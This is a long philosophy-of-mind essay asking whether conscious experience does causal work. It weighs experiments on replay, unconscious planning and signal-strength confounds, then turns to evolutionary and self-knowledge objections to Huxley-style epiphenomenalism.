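Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues (2024), in *Replay in Human Visual Cortex*, provided more direct evidence and described the replay they found as "independent of consciousness". Thirty-nine people learned to press a different button for each of six animal pictures. The order of the pictures then became partly predictable, but nobody told them this. In one version, each animal had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by its neighbour in a fixed ring. People came to respond faster to pictures that were likely to come next, including those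 likely two steps ahead. Nineteen people said afterwards that they had noticed some order and 20 said they had not, but both groups had learned about equally well. Replay during pauses in the task was unrelated to whether people had noticed the order.

In this study, awareness meant knowing the sequence. The researchers didn't ask participants whether animals had come to mind during the pauses, so participants may have consciously experienced the replay without realising that the pictures had an order. The comparison between the groups is also weak, because with 19 and 20 people it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Eleven of the 19 people who said they had noticed an order then gave ratings of the sequence that looked like guesses. When the researchers published the study in 2025, they replaced "independent of consciousness" in the title with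 "implicit learning", which is closer to what they measured.

The participants also had nothing to plan, since they only had to press the button that went with each picture. The study is fairly good evidence that people can learn what tends to follow what without noticing. It doesn't show that the brain uses this knowledge without awareness to choose between actions.

### The dispute over unconscious planning

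That gap is central to a disagreement published in June 2026. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn argue in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning* that unconscious model-based planning probably does not exist. If so, conscious vision cannot have evolved to help with it, as Fleming and Michel suppose it did. Conscious vision must then serve either conscious planning or something else, and Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn think it serves something else.

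Conscious planning is hard to reconcile with Fleming and Michel's theory, in which simulations mostly stay unconscious so that people don't mistake them for the world. They allow for conscious imagery, which they think people at first take as real to some degree and then correct. But if all planning were conscious, the theory would need another explanation of how people tell imagined events from real ones.

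There are good reasons to doubt that people plan unconsciously. Replay may have uses other than planning, and planning seems to take people effort. Researchers often measure planning with a two-step task, in which people choose between two symbols. The left one leads to room A 70 per cent of the time and to room B 30 per cent of the time, and the right one does the reverse. Suppose someone chooses left, lands in room B and wins money. A model-free learner will choose left again because left was followed by a reward, while a model-based learner will switch to right because right is more likely to lead back to room B. In 2013, Ross Otto and colleagues found that people behaved more like model-free learners when they did a memory task at the same time.

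But a memory task doesn't have this effect on people who have practised the two-step task. So with practice, people can use a model of the world while doing something else. This weakens the case that planning must always be slow and deliberate. It doesn't show that planning can be unconscious, because people can do something automatically and still be aware of doing it.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further than Fleming and Michel. In his 2023 book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, which Lundh (2026) reviews under the same title, he argues that planning, deliberation and even conversation can run on unconscious mental models. He thinks people need conscious thought mainly when something unexpected happens, such as a change of topic. Lundh objects that people may need consciousness to build a model, even if they can use it unconsciously later. The animal-picture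 experiment is some evidence against this, because 20 people learned a small model of the sequence without noticing any order. But they saw every picture clearly, so they may still have needed to be conscious of the pictures to learn it.

Other commentators on Fleming and Michel raised related doubts. MacIver and Dombeck, in *No consciousness without continents*, support the link with life on land, but say the theory doesn't explain conscious planning, which matters to humans and perhaps to other animals. Suddendorf and Redshaw, in *Peeking ahead in space and time*, point out that children develop planning and reality monitoring relatively late and that not all land animals have them, and ask for clearer definitions of both. If young children see consciously before they can plan, conscious vision must have some use besides planning, at least at that age.

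In *Looking ahead*, their reply to the commentaries, Fleming and Michel maintain that conscious experience, reality monitoring and planning are connected, and clarify how. Their original article had already explained that by planning they mean a quick simulation of what might happen next, as distinct from effortful thought. An animal might need such a simulation when a predator disappears behind a tree. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call planning. The rest is about whether these simulations ever guide a choice without the person being aware of them, which an experiment could test.

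### An experiment that could settle it

Participants could first learn their way round eight rooms, each with a clearly visible picture. On every trial, the experimenters would announce that one passage had closed and name a room to reach. Participants would have about a second to choose a door, and a scanner fast enough to follow replay would record their brain activity before the choice. Afterwards, participants would say whether they had thought of any rooms along the way.

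The design is meant to rule out simpler strategies. Values stored from earlier rewards would be useless because the goal keeps changing. A stored successor representation would be unreliable because it would include the closed passage. And because people would learn about the goal and the closure at the same time, they could not update their stored predictions in advance. To choose well, they would have to search the map at that moment.

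If Fleming and Michel are right, people should often choose the correct door even when they say they thought of no rooms, and replay of the correct route should come before those choices. If Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn are right, people who thought of no rooms should do no better than a simple strategy allows. Either result could be disputed, because people might forget a fleeting thought within a second, or need more than a second to search eight rooms.

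*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which people learned where a series of choices led, then learned something new about the end of the path without going back to the beginning. The evidence suggested that replay between tasks helped them revise their early choices. But people can think about a task deliberately while they rest, so the result doesn't settle whether planning requires awareness.

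### Claims of complex unconscious reasoning

Some psychologists have claimed that people can do far more than this without awareness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mining the Unconscious* describes Ran Hassin's argument, which is based on how little people can be conscious of at once. Someone reading a simple sentence attentively, for example, thinks of nothing else. Hassin concludes that any general explanation of human behaviour has to include the unconscious. His conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that unconscious processes can do everything conscious thought does.

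In 2012, Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues reported that people could do arithmetic without awareness. They showed one eye a problem such as "9 − 3 − 4" while flickering patterns shown to the other eye kept people from seeing it. People then read a number aloud slightly faster if it was the answer, "2". This happened with subtraction but not addition, which is odd if people were calculating. The researchers also reported that people noticed hidden phrases sooner when the phrases had unusual meanings.

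Other researchers have cast serious doubt on both results. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann re-examined the arithmetic data in 2018 and found the evidence for unconscious calculation weak. In the same year, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues reported ten large experiments on hidden words and phrases and found no sign that people understood them without awareness. These findings fit the view that reasoning has to start from information people are conscious of. But the flickering patterns probably weaken the signal as well as hiding it, so the findings may show only that nobody can reason from a very poor signal.

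Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed in 2006 that people make better complicated choices if they don't consciously think about them. Participants read a dozen facts about each of four cars and then either thought about their choice for four minutes or solved anagrams. Those who solved anagrams chose the best car more often. Participants had read the facts consciously, so the experiment tested whether the thinking that followed could be unconscious. That makes it more relevant than the hidden sums to whether planning must be conscious.

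In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for distracted people. Their pooled analysis of earlier studies suggested that the effect had come mainly from studies with small samples. Even a reliable advantage would have been hard to interpret, because the distracted people might have decided while reading about the cars.

### Planning days ahead

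The cook might decide on Tuesday to buy a pan with a handle that stays cool on Saturday. Nobody has shown that replay lasting a fraction of a second can produce a plan like that. In *On the Necessity of Consciousness for Sophisticated Human Action*, Baumeister, Lau and colleagues (2018) argue that such planning needs conscious thought, by which they mean thinking that people can report. They accept that unconscious processes carry out the movements, and that paying conscious attention to a practised skill can make it worse. They think conscious thought affects behaviour indirectly, works best well before the action, and matters most when several futures are possible, a situation they call the "matrix of maybe".

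Researchers who argue that conscious thought affects behaviour rely on experiments that change what people consciously think and then measure what they do. For example, imagining an action makes people more likely to perform it, and mental practice improves skills. They also cite implementation intentions, which are plans such as "if I pass the kitchen shop on Saturday, I will go in and buy the pan". In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found that the plans improved people's success in reaching goals by about 0.65 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Once people have made such a plan, seeing the shop can trigger the action with little further thought.

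Baumeister and colleagues also say that logical reasoning needs conscious thought. In experiments by Nathan DeWall, Baumeister and a colleague, people solved fewer logic problems when they had to remember something else at the same time. Priming them with words related to logic, without their realising it, did not help, but consciously trying to reason well did.

Baumeister and colleagues explain what they mean by a cause with an account by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The cook's intention to buy a pan is not enough for the purchase, because the shop must also be open and the cook must have the money. The cook could also get a new pan without intending to buy one, if a friend gave them one. But the intention was an essential part of the set of conditions that led to the purchase, which makes it a cause on Mackie's account.

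The experiments are good evidence that plans people can report affect what they do days later, but weaker evidence that the plans have to be conscious. Most compare people who made a conscious plan with people who made none, rather than with people who made the same plan without awareness, which nobody knows how to arrange. Telling people to plan also changes their brain activity, and Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot separate conscious thought from the brain activity that goes with it. An epiphenomenalist can accept all of these results and say that the brain activity alone caused the behaviour.

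## Whether experience itself does the work of conscious processing

Even if people can't learn to base choices on a symbol, or plan a route round an obstacle, unless they are aware of it, it doesn't follow that their experience of the symbol or obstacle helps them do so. Trials with awareness usually differ from trials without it in other ways, above all in how strongly the brain registers the stimulus. And if awareness were the only difference, the brain process that accompanies the experience might still produce the learning or planning by itself, whether or not the person felt anything.

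### Strong and weak signals

It would be a mistake to conclude that all vision requires consciousness by comparing people whose eyes are open with people whose eyes are shut, because shutting the eyes also blocks visual information. Michel gives this example in a comment on *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. He thinks that most research on what consciousness does makes a subtler version of the same mistake. Masking or dimming a picture makes people unaware of it, but also leaves the brain with very little information about it. The unaware trials then show what people can do with almost no signal, which may be much less than they could do unconsciously with a good one.

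Michel uses "signal strength" to mean how well a person can tell a stimulus from others. This is different from the stimulus's physical strength, because the signal from a tone weakens when somebody stops attending to it, even if the tone is as loud as before. Michel adds in *Consciousness doesn't do that* that hard tasks need stronger signals than easy ones, just as he could match an Olympic weightlifter at lifting 20 grams but not at lifting a heavy barbell. If people who are unaware of a stimulus manage an easy task but fail a hard one, weak signals may explain both results.

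Michel applies this to trace conditioning, which is harder than delay conditioning because a silent gap separates the tone from the puff of air. Distracted people fail to learn across the gap even if experimenters have told them exactly how the tone and the puff are related, so knowing the relation isn't enough. Researchers have also reported trace conditioning during sleep and under anaesthesia. Michel infers that distraction weakens the signal from the tone, which matters only when the task is hard, and that awareness isn't needed to explain the results.

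### Matching performance

One remedy is to compare people who are more aware with people who are less aware but do equally well on the task. Keeping the picture the same is not enough. In *Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing*, for example, researchers briefly show the same picture on each trial and sort the trials by whether people say they saw it. But the brain responds to the picture more strongly on some trials than on others, and people are usually more accurate when they say they saw it.

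Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, explain how to change people's confidence without changing their accuracy. Suppose people judge whether a line tilts left or right. On each trial, the brain arrives at a number that tends to be positive for a right tilt and negative for a left tilt. People answer "right" if the number is above zero, and say they are sure if it is above 2 or below −2. One display gives weak, steady evidence, and the other gives evidence that is twice as strong on average but also varies twice as much. People are equally accurate with both displays, but they say they are sure more often with the second because the number is more often above 2 or below −2.

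| | Steady display | Variable display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average evidence, left and right tilts | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| *d′* (gap between averages ÷ standard deviation) | 2 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 84% | 84% |
| Answers people are sure of | 16% | 52% |

With the steady display, a right-tilted line gives a number above 2 only when the evidence is at least one standard deviation above its average, which happens on about 16 per cent of trials. With the variable display, the average is 2, so half the trials exceed it, and people are sure of the wrong answer on another 2 per cent. If people used the tilt better in a further task after seeing the variable display, their accuracy about the tilt could not explain the difference.

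Ai Koizumi, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau did experiments like this in 2015. When they added dots to a moving pattern but kept the same proportion moving together, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. They then used striped patterns, matched in a similar way, to tell people which task to prepare for or whether to hold back a response. Greater confidence gave people no advantage. Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, found that greater confidence didn't help people hold a pattern in mind either.

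This is only weak evidence that awareness adds nothing. In Koizumi's experiments, average confidence rose from about 2 to 2.3 on a four-point scale in one comparison and from 2.3 to 2.5 in another. People were probably somewhat aware of the pattern in every condition, so the experiments could have missed a benefit that appears when people go from seeing nothing to seeing something. Morales and colleagues also point out that people who judge the tilt equally well in two displays may still notice the line more easily in one of them.

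The contrast in awareness is larger in the blindsight patient GY. In 2011, Navindra Persaud and colleagues adjusted their displays until GY was equally accurate in his blind and sighted fields. He was still worse at judging whether his answers were right in the blind field, though better than chance. He also tended to fail when he had to name the location opposite to where stripes had appeared in that field. Michel therefore thinks that judging one's own accuracy and overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule are the best candidates for functions that depend on consciousness. However, much of this evidence comes from one man with brain damage.

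According to *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, few researchers control for performance in their experiments, even among those who agree that they should. Most of the failures to learn or reason from masked stimuli are therefore open to Michel's objection, including those in Skora and colleagues' experiments.

### Height and bone length

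Matching for signal strength would be a mistake if it were part of what consciousness is. To test whether height helps people at basketball, researchers might compare tall and short people with the same skin colour, but they would not match the groups for bone length, because longer bones are most of what makes people taller. Michel and Lau both discuss this comparison, and answer that consciousness and signal strength can vary separately. Some blindsight patients are right up to 90 per cent of the time about things they say they don't see.

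Schwitzgebel replies that height can also vary while bone length stays the same. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A researcher who held bone length fixed by comparing the same players in the morning and the evening would probably conclude that height hardly matters, but the comparison would have excluded most of what makes people tall.

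He thinks something similar may happen in consciousness research. According to global workspace theory, a state is conscious when the brain makes it widely available for further use. If one of those uses is telling stimuli apart, then matching people's ability to do so removes part of the difference in consciousness. The method is therefore safe only if the workspace theory is false, so using it as evidence against that theory would be circular. Morales and colleagues accept that, for a workspace theorist, matching "might eliminate too much".

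Michel answers that blindsight is nothing like a centimetre of height, because patients can perform very well without awareness and people can perform badly with it. He adds that workspace theorists already accept that people can tell some stimuli apart unconsciously, so they can't say that this ability begins only after the broadcast. They could say that the broadcast improves it, but differences in the signal before the broadcast would still be a problem. He also asks for a principle explaining why signal strength matters when people wear blurring glasses but not when experimenters use a mask.

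Lau answers that researchers want to know what experience is in general, including in animals, so unusual cases count. By analogy, jellyfish have height but no bones, which is enough to refute a general theory that height is bone length. Schwitzgebel suggests that blindsight patients may do things differently, like people with very short bones who stand on plastic frames, and that bone length would still account for most of everyone else's height.

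Another commenter compares Michel's reasoning with Kim's exclusion argument, which holds that a sufficient neural cause makes a distinct mental cause superfluous. Showing that signal strength helps people plan doesn't rule out a role for awareness, because a strong signal might produce the awareness that makes planning possible. Awareness might also improve the signal. In that case, comparing people only at equal signal strength would underestimate the effect of awareness, just as comparing only people in the same job underestimates the effect of education on income, since education raises income partly by getting people better-paid jobs. Michel objects that simple models like these don't fit the evidence, because some learning survives without awareness when the signal is strong. The models could allow for exceptions, but then someone would have to show that blindsight is an exception and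 not evidence of how vision usually works.

Michel's more modest request seems right that researchers who say a function fails without consciousness should show that the unconscious signal was good enough to use. It is less clear whether they must match performance exactly, and this depends partly on whether blindsight is unconscious. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites evidence that blindsight and some other forms of supposedly unconscious perception disappear when people can report faint experiences on a graded scale. If blindsight is faint awareness, it is much weaker evidence that signal strength and consciousness are separate.

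### The process and the feeling

Suppose researchers overcame these problems and found a brain process that went with awareness and that people needed for planning. There is already a candidate for a process that goes with awareness. In 2006, Lau and Richard Passingham flashed a square or a diamond before a mask. They found two timings of the mask at which people identified the shape equally accurately but said they saw it more often at one than at the other. In brain scans, only activity in part of the prefrontal cortex reflected this difference. If people turned out to need that activity for planning, conscious processing would have a function, but the experience itself might still have none.

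In 1992, the philosopher John Searle discussed people who could walk home, drive or play the piano during some epileptic seizures, but only in a routine way. He took them to be unconscious and concluded that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. Block, who warns against confusing experience with access, replied that they might still have been experiencing the road or the piano. They had clearly lost access, and that loss would explain their rigid behaviour. Likewise, an experiment that removes both access and experience can't show which of them a behaviour depends on.

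Even when people have an experience, it may not be what helps them. When asked to remember the angle of some stripes, most people feel that they rely on a mental picture. But people with aphantasia, who report having no visual imagery, do equally well on such tasks. Researchers can read the remembered angle from activity in their visual cortex, and the more accurately they can read it, the better the person does. Michel concludes that people do the task using the brain's representation of the angle, whether or not it comes with a picture. People with aphantasia may have some other experience while remembering, such as a wordless sense of the angle, so this evidence counts against a role for imagery but not against a role for experience in general.

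In a commentary on Fleming and Michel's article, the philosopher Adina Roskies raises a related problem. Fleming and Michel think consciousness marks the brain's picture of the world as reliable. Roskies mostly accepts this account of what consciousness does but points out that information can be marked as special in many ways. A meteorologist can tick the readings from a good thermometer, and nobody thinks the tick involves any experience. The account therefore doesn't explain why the brain's way of marking information should involve experience.

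Herzog and Doerig go further and object that consciousness may be epiphenomenal because these functions can run without it. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion needs more support. Experience might perform these functions in people even if something else could, as water does in Block's hydraulic computer. The objection shows that Fleming and Michel haven't explained why we have experiences, but not that experiences do nothing.

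Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, recommend asking, for each ability, whether some aspect of consciousness makes it possible, improves it or gets in its way. They reject the idea that consciousness has a function only if some ability is impossible without it. Seeing a person's face, for example, helps people recognise emotions faster, although they can often recognise them without seeing it. Their question is a better one for experimenters, but answering it would not show that the experience itself helps, because the neural process behind the experience could improve the ability without the feeling adding anything.

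Some artificial agents learn by the temporal difference algorithm that Schultz and colleagues compared with dopamine signals, and some plan by searching a model. These agents would show that learning and planning need no experience only if they had none themselves. Moncoucy and colleagues think that a simple agent can maximise its reward without caring about it, and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, probably have no experiences, partly because experience requires some sensitivity to one's own sensations. Morales and colleagues also think that current systems that classify images are unlikely to be conscious. These judgements are reasonable, but they rest on views about what experience requires, not on measurements of it. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that the workspace theory doesn't settle whether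 AI systems are conscious. Mazor notes that a recent wave of arguments that only living things can be conscious coincided with worries about the moral implications of conscious AI, though he allows that there may be good reasons for the view. Even if the agents feel nothing, people might still learn and plan partly through feelings.

No experiment could remove an experience while leaving everything else about a person the same. The psychologist Michael Cohen and Dennett argued that scientists can't confirm or refute the idea of experience without access, and so should abandon it. In *The methodological puzzle*, Phillips replies that their argument works at most against experience with no function at all. A person might show signs of an experience, such as an emotional reaction, without being able to report it or reason about it. Researchers may therefore be able to separate experience from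 access, but to separate it from every function, they would need evidence of the experience that didn't depend on any of its effects.

### Looking for something only experience could do

Lacalli (2026), in *The function(s) of consciousness revisited*, starts by conceding that knowing every effect of the brain signal that produces awareness wouldn't tell researchers whether the awareness itself had effects. He also accepts that, for any function of consciousness, an unfelt mechanism might produce the same behaviour using the same energy. To show that consciousness has an advantage, he therefore looks for a property of experience that unfelt mechanisms couldn't copy.

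The only one Lacalli can identify so far is what he calls position-dependence. He supposes that small groups of neurons each produce one sensation, and that a group's physical location affects where its sensation appears in the visual scene. Together these sensations would make up the two-dimensional scene that people see. A person could then direct their gaze around this scene and, Lacalli thinks, pick out important features in a way no reflex could. Infants would learn to do this in the months after birth, and so learn to control their own actions. When the pan clatters, a reflex might turn the cook's eyes towards the noise, but the cook would look for the cloth by moving attention around the scene.

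Lacalli's proposal is more specific than most. It implies that conscious and reflexive control of gaze should work by different mechanisms, which researchers could look for. But finding a difference wouldn't show that experience was responsible for it. The midbrain contains a map of visual space in which the location of active neurons determines where the eyes move, and we can explain how the map works without mentioning experience. A camera can also use a map of a scene to search it. Lacalli's argument needs the extra premise that a neuron's location matters because of how things look to the person. He says that his analysis doesn't explain why consciousness evolved.

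Ukachoke argues that experience has effects because brain circuits need information about what a pain was like in order to report it. This argument does not depend on finding anything unusual in how neurons work. Ukachoke accepts that the pain exerts no force on neurons and could not produce the report without the circuits. On this view, the pain is a cause in the limited sense that it helps determine the content of the report.

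This would give the pain a smaller role than most people expect. Ukachoke allows that the pain may not affect later events that don't involve what it felt like. Fetching a cloth may be one of these, since the cook only has to know that the handle burns. The argument also depends on what pain is. If the pain is the underlying brain activity, as identity theorists think, it does supply the information. If it is something beyond that activity, the circuits could get all the information they need from the activity alone.

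Moncoucy and colleagues grant that a zombie could in principle learn from burns without feeling them, but they treat this as a merely logical possibility that shows nothing about how humans learn. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that imagining a zombie shows that our own feelings have no effect. But Huxley could accept it too. He thought that certain brain events always produce certain feelings, so no living person could have the brain activity without the pain, and he still held that the pain had no effect.

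## Whether an experience without effects could have evolved or be known

The most serious objections to Huxley's view that feelings have no effects don't rely on experiments. If no pain has ever affected what an animal did, natural selection cannot have favoured animals for feeling it. And if the cook's pain had no effect on what the cook said, it is hard to see how anybody could learn about it from the words "that hurt".

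### By-products of evolution

Karl Popper thought natural selection was a strong argument against Huxley's epiphenomenalism. Mørch reconstructs his reasoning in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* as follows. Experience evolved, and useless features do not evolve. If epiphenomenalism were true, experience would be useless, so epiphenomenalism is false.

The weak premise is that useless features do not evolve. Jackson's 1982 counterexample was the polar bear's heavy coat. The weight does the bear no good, but it evolved because bears needed thick coats to keep warm. Biologists call such a feature a by-product, or a spandrel, and *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015) considers whether experience is one. Epiphenomenalists say that selection favoured the brain activity that made animals avoid burns, and that pain accompanied this activity.

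The comparison isn't perfect, since anyone who knows some physics can see why a thick coat must be heavy, but nobody can see why that brain activity must hurt. It is still enough to defeat Popper's argument. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* makes a similar point to Popper's, that selection acts only on outward consequences and so cannot act on inner states that have none. Epiphenomenalists can agree, because on their view selection never acted on the pain.

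### Why burns hurt

The psychologist William James gave a better argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He observed that burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. This is easy to explain if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes. If feelings do nothing, burns might just as well give "thrills of delight" and breathing might be agony. The cook could enjoy the burn and still drop the pan, say "that hurt" and fetch the cloth.

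James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved things that were not vital or that not everyone encounters. He quoted a physiologist's remark that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely.

William Robinson, who defends epiphenomenalism, calls the argument "formidable" in *James's Evolutionary Argument* (2014). He explains that it is a comparison of hypotheses. What is good for us generally matches what feels good. If feelings have effects, selection can explain this match, but if they have none, the match seems to have no explanation. So the hypothesis that feelings have effects is better, other things being equal.

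Mørch argues that the match we have was unlikely to arise by luck, because the reverse match would have been just as likely, and pain might also have gone with harmless things such as seeing colours. If the match had been different, people would still be here and would behave as they do now, but their lives would be miserable or absurd. So the match can't be explained by saying that otherwise nobody would be here to ask about it.

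How much luck it would take for harm to feel unpleasant depends on whether each kind of harm had to match its feeling separately. If ten kinds of harm each had an independent, even chance of feeling unpleasant, the chance that all ten would is 1 in 1,024. If a single connection made every kind of harm unpleasant, the chance could be as high as 1 in 2.

*William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (Klein, 2019) argues that selection seems to have shaped feelings such as pain directly. James himself explained some traits as by-products. He included extreme fear of heights because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good. By contrast, people largely agree about the pains that go with serious threats to life. Almost everyone, in any culture, would rather have chapped lips than pass a gallstone. Klein compares this large and stable pattern to the pecten, a complicated structure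 in birds' eyes. Biologists concluded that the pecten was an adaptation before they had a good idea of its function, because they think complexity of that kind evolves only by selection. *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* similarly argues that consciousness seems adaptive both in how sensations are structured and in whether they are pleasant.

Klein's argument makes it harder to treat the feelings as a random by-product, but a by-product of something complicated can be complicated too. The shadow of a pecten has a complicated outline, although selection never acted on the shadow. If selection arranged the brain's responses to injury from mild to severe, and stronger responses caused worse pains, the pains would have the same order even if they had no effects. Klein's pattern doesn't explain why the stronger responses feel worse rather than better.

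### Does Robinson explain the match or assume it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Robinson's reply to James, which begins with the brain's sensory systems and a reward system. The sensory systems tell stimuli apart, which helps with longer-term planning, and their activity causes sensations such as heat. The reward system makes an animal repeat or avoid whatever activated that system. Selection can explain why the two work together, because animals do better when signals of harm set off avoidance.

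Robinson then claims that the word "pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to the conscious effect of the reward activity that makes an animal continue or repeat something. Likewise, "displeasure" refers to the conscious effect of the activity that makes it stop. On this view, if burns set off avoidance, they cause displeasure, and the match between feelings and usefulness follows from the match between the two brain systems.

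The part about brain systems does explain something, because it replaces many coincidences with one. If hunger, burns and suffocation all act on the same avoidance system, a single link between that system and unpleasantness makes all of them feel bad, which raises the chance of the match from one in 1,024 to one in two.

The claim about words doesn't remove the last coincidence. Suppose the link were reversed, so that the brain activity that makes people avoid things felt like a warm bath, and the activity that makes them seek things felt like a burn. By Robinson's definition, the burning feeling would be "pleasure" in that world, and it would go with useful things. James wanted to know why our feelings aren't reversed in this way, and a rule about what to call them doesn't explain that. An epiphenomenalist such as Robinson can hardly reply that there is nothing more to feeling bad than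 making people stop, because a feeling that makes people stop has effects.

### Whether the rival views do better

James assumed that selection could explain the match if feelings had effects. Joseph Corabi, whom Robinson was answering, pointed out a gap in this reasoning, and Robinson agrees with him about it. Suppose that interactionism is true but that pain attracts animals and pleasure repels them. Selection would then have favoured animals that felt pleasure when burned, because the pleasure would have driven them away from the fire. So selection explains why burns cause whichever feeling makes animals avoid them, but not why that feeling is pain. Each of the main views has to add a claim of its own:

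| View | What must be true for selection to make burns hurt |
| --- | --- |
| Epiphenomenalism | The brain activity that causes avoidance also causes pain |
| Interactionism | Pain causes avoidance |
| Physicalism | Pain is the brain activity that causes avoidance |

Each view predicts that burns hurt only with its extra claim. Mørch concludes that the standard versions of these views explain the match no better than epiphenomenalism does.

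Physicalists can object that an identity doesn't need explaining. People who learn that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, for example, don't ask why he was. Robinson and Chalmers reply that, unlike ordinary identities, the identity of pain with brain activity continues to seem puzzling. Papineau's account of why pain seems non-physical might explain this puzzlement. If it does, physicalists have an advantage, because an identity, unlike the epiphenomenalists' law, is not an additional fact about the world. But this advantage comes from the identity theory, which has to be believable on other grounds, rather than from the claim that feelings have effects.

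Mørch thinks a different view, "phenomenal powers", explains the match. On this view, pain makes people try to avoid it because of how it feels. She imagines Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and knows almost nothing about it. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that anyone who felt the same would try to avoid it unless they had some reason to put up with it. If Mørch is right, we don't need natural selection to explain why pain doesn't attract people, since a feeling like that could not attract anyone by itself.

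Maya's confidence might just be an expectation that evolution built into her. Mørch answers that people can imagine other deep-seated expectations failing, such as one object moving another from a distance, even if the idea strikes them as absurd, but they cannot imagine the feel of pain alone making somebody want more of it. Pain asymbolia seems to be a counterexample, but she thinks patients with the condition have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness.

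This is the best available explanation of the match, although Maya's insight may show only that the urge to make a pain stop is part of how the pain feels. The view also has to explain how the feeling fits in with the other causes of movement. If pain is a cause in addition to the physical ones, Mørch needs the gap in physics that interactionists have not found. If it is the inner nature of brain activity, she faces the problems of Russellian monism. James's argument shows that epiphenomenalists have a coincidence to explain, but so do most of their opponents.

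### What evolution can tell researchers

Outside this dispute, most researchers assume that consciousness has a function and disagree about how much its history can reveal. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, the introduction to a collection of papers from November 2025, argues that the question of what consciousness evolved for should be central, because knowing its function would let researchers test which species carry it out. It adds that finding a function only experience could perform would undermine the idea of zombies, but concedes that this might seem to beg the question against people who believe zombies are possible.

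de Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, oppose what they call "evolution-first" approaches. Their main example is Walter Veit's theory. Veit argues that animals faced far more complicated choices during the Cambrian explosion, between 540 and 520 million years ago, and that feelings evolved as a common currency for making them. de Weerd and Dung object that to test such a theory, researchers need evidence about when consciousness arose that doesn't come from a theory about consciousness today. Otherwise the reasoning is circular: somebody works out from a theory that consciousness began at a certain time, and then counts that date as support for the theory. The same warning applies to dating conscious vision to the move from water to land.

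de Weerd and Dung think that the main evidence has to come from living people and animals, with evolutionary reasoning in a supporting role. This seems right, because fossils can show that an animal had large eyes or a complex body but not what it felt. It also means that evolutionary research is unlikely to settle the argument with Huxley. de Weerd and Dung assume for the sake of argument that consciousness has a function, which is exactly what he denied.

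### The words "I am in pain"

The other main objection comes from an example James gave when describing epiphenomenalism, which he opposed. If epiphenomenalism is true, someone who knew Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings thoroughly could explain every mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning any thoughts. The same would also be true of the cook's "that hurt" and of every book defending epiphenomenalism.

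This is why critics call epiphenomenalism self-stultifying, meaning that if it were true, nobody could have good reason to believe it.

1. To know about a pain, a person must be affected by it.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, pain has no physical effects.
3. So either the cook doesn't know about the pain, or the cook's knowledge isn't what makes the cook talk about it.

Epiphenomenalists can't defend their view by saying that pain causes a belief and the belief causes what we say about it, because the pain would then have a physical effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful reason for rejecting epiphenomenalism.

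Critics also say that epiphenomenalists could not know about other people's pain, because we infer it from behaviour. This objection is weaker. The cook can infer that a burn hurts a colleague because their bodies are much alike. Inferring similar effects from similar causes is at least as safe as inferring pain from behaviour. But the cook can do this only if they know that their own burns hurt.

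### Knowing a pain that does nothing

Robinson answers the charge by examining the interactionist's view. Suppose that the burn causes one brain event, which causes the pain, which causes a second brain event, which causes a third that leads to the words. The pain doesn't cause the third event directly, yet interactionists accept that the third event conveys knowledge of the pain. Nothing in the third event shows whether it came from the pain or from the pain's cause. Robinson argues that it is informative because it would not have happened without the pain. This is equally true on the epiphenomenalist's view, where the first brain event causes both the pain and the second brain event.

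People do know some things in this way. A forecaster can know from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, though the storm did not cause the reading. Robinson's reply also shows what is wrong with claiming that the cook would say "that hurt" with or without the pain. With the laws as they are, the cook could be free of pain only if the brain activity were different, and then the cook would not say it. The cook would say it without the pain only if the laws were different. *Physical-Effect Epiphenomenalism and Common Underlying Causes* (2012) rejects the reply that a shared cause is enough for knowledge.

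Forecasters came to trust barometers by seeing the storms arrive. If epiphenomenalism is true, nobody can check a sign of pain in this way, because every record of a past pain, in a diary or in the brain, is caused by brain activity, not by the pain. So the reply shows that the cook's words can be a reliable sign of pain if the right law holds, but it gives nobody a way to check whether it does.

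Chalmers argued in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind* that people can know about an experience even if it causes nothing. He held that they are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that the cook's pain is part of the cook's belief about it, so the belief could hardly exist without the pain. This is plausible for someone who is in pain at that moment. But on this view the belief doesn't explain what the cook says, because a zombie would also say "I am directly acquainted with my pain" for the same physical reasons, even though its claim would be false.

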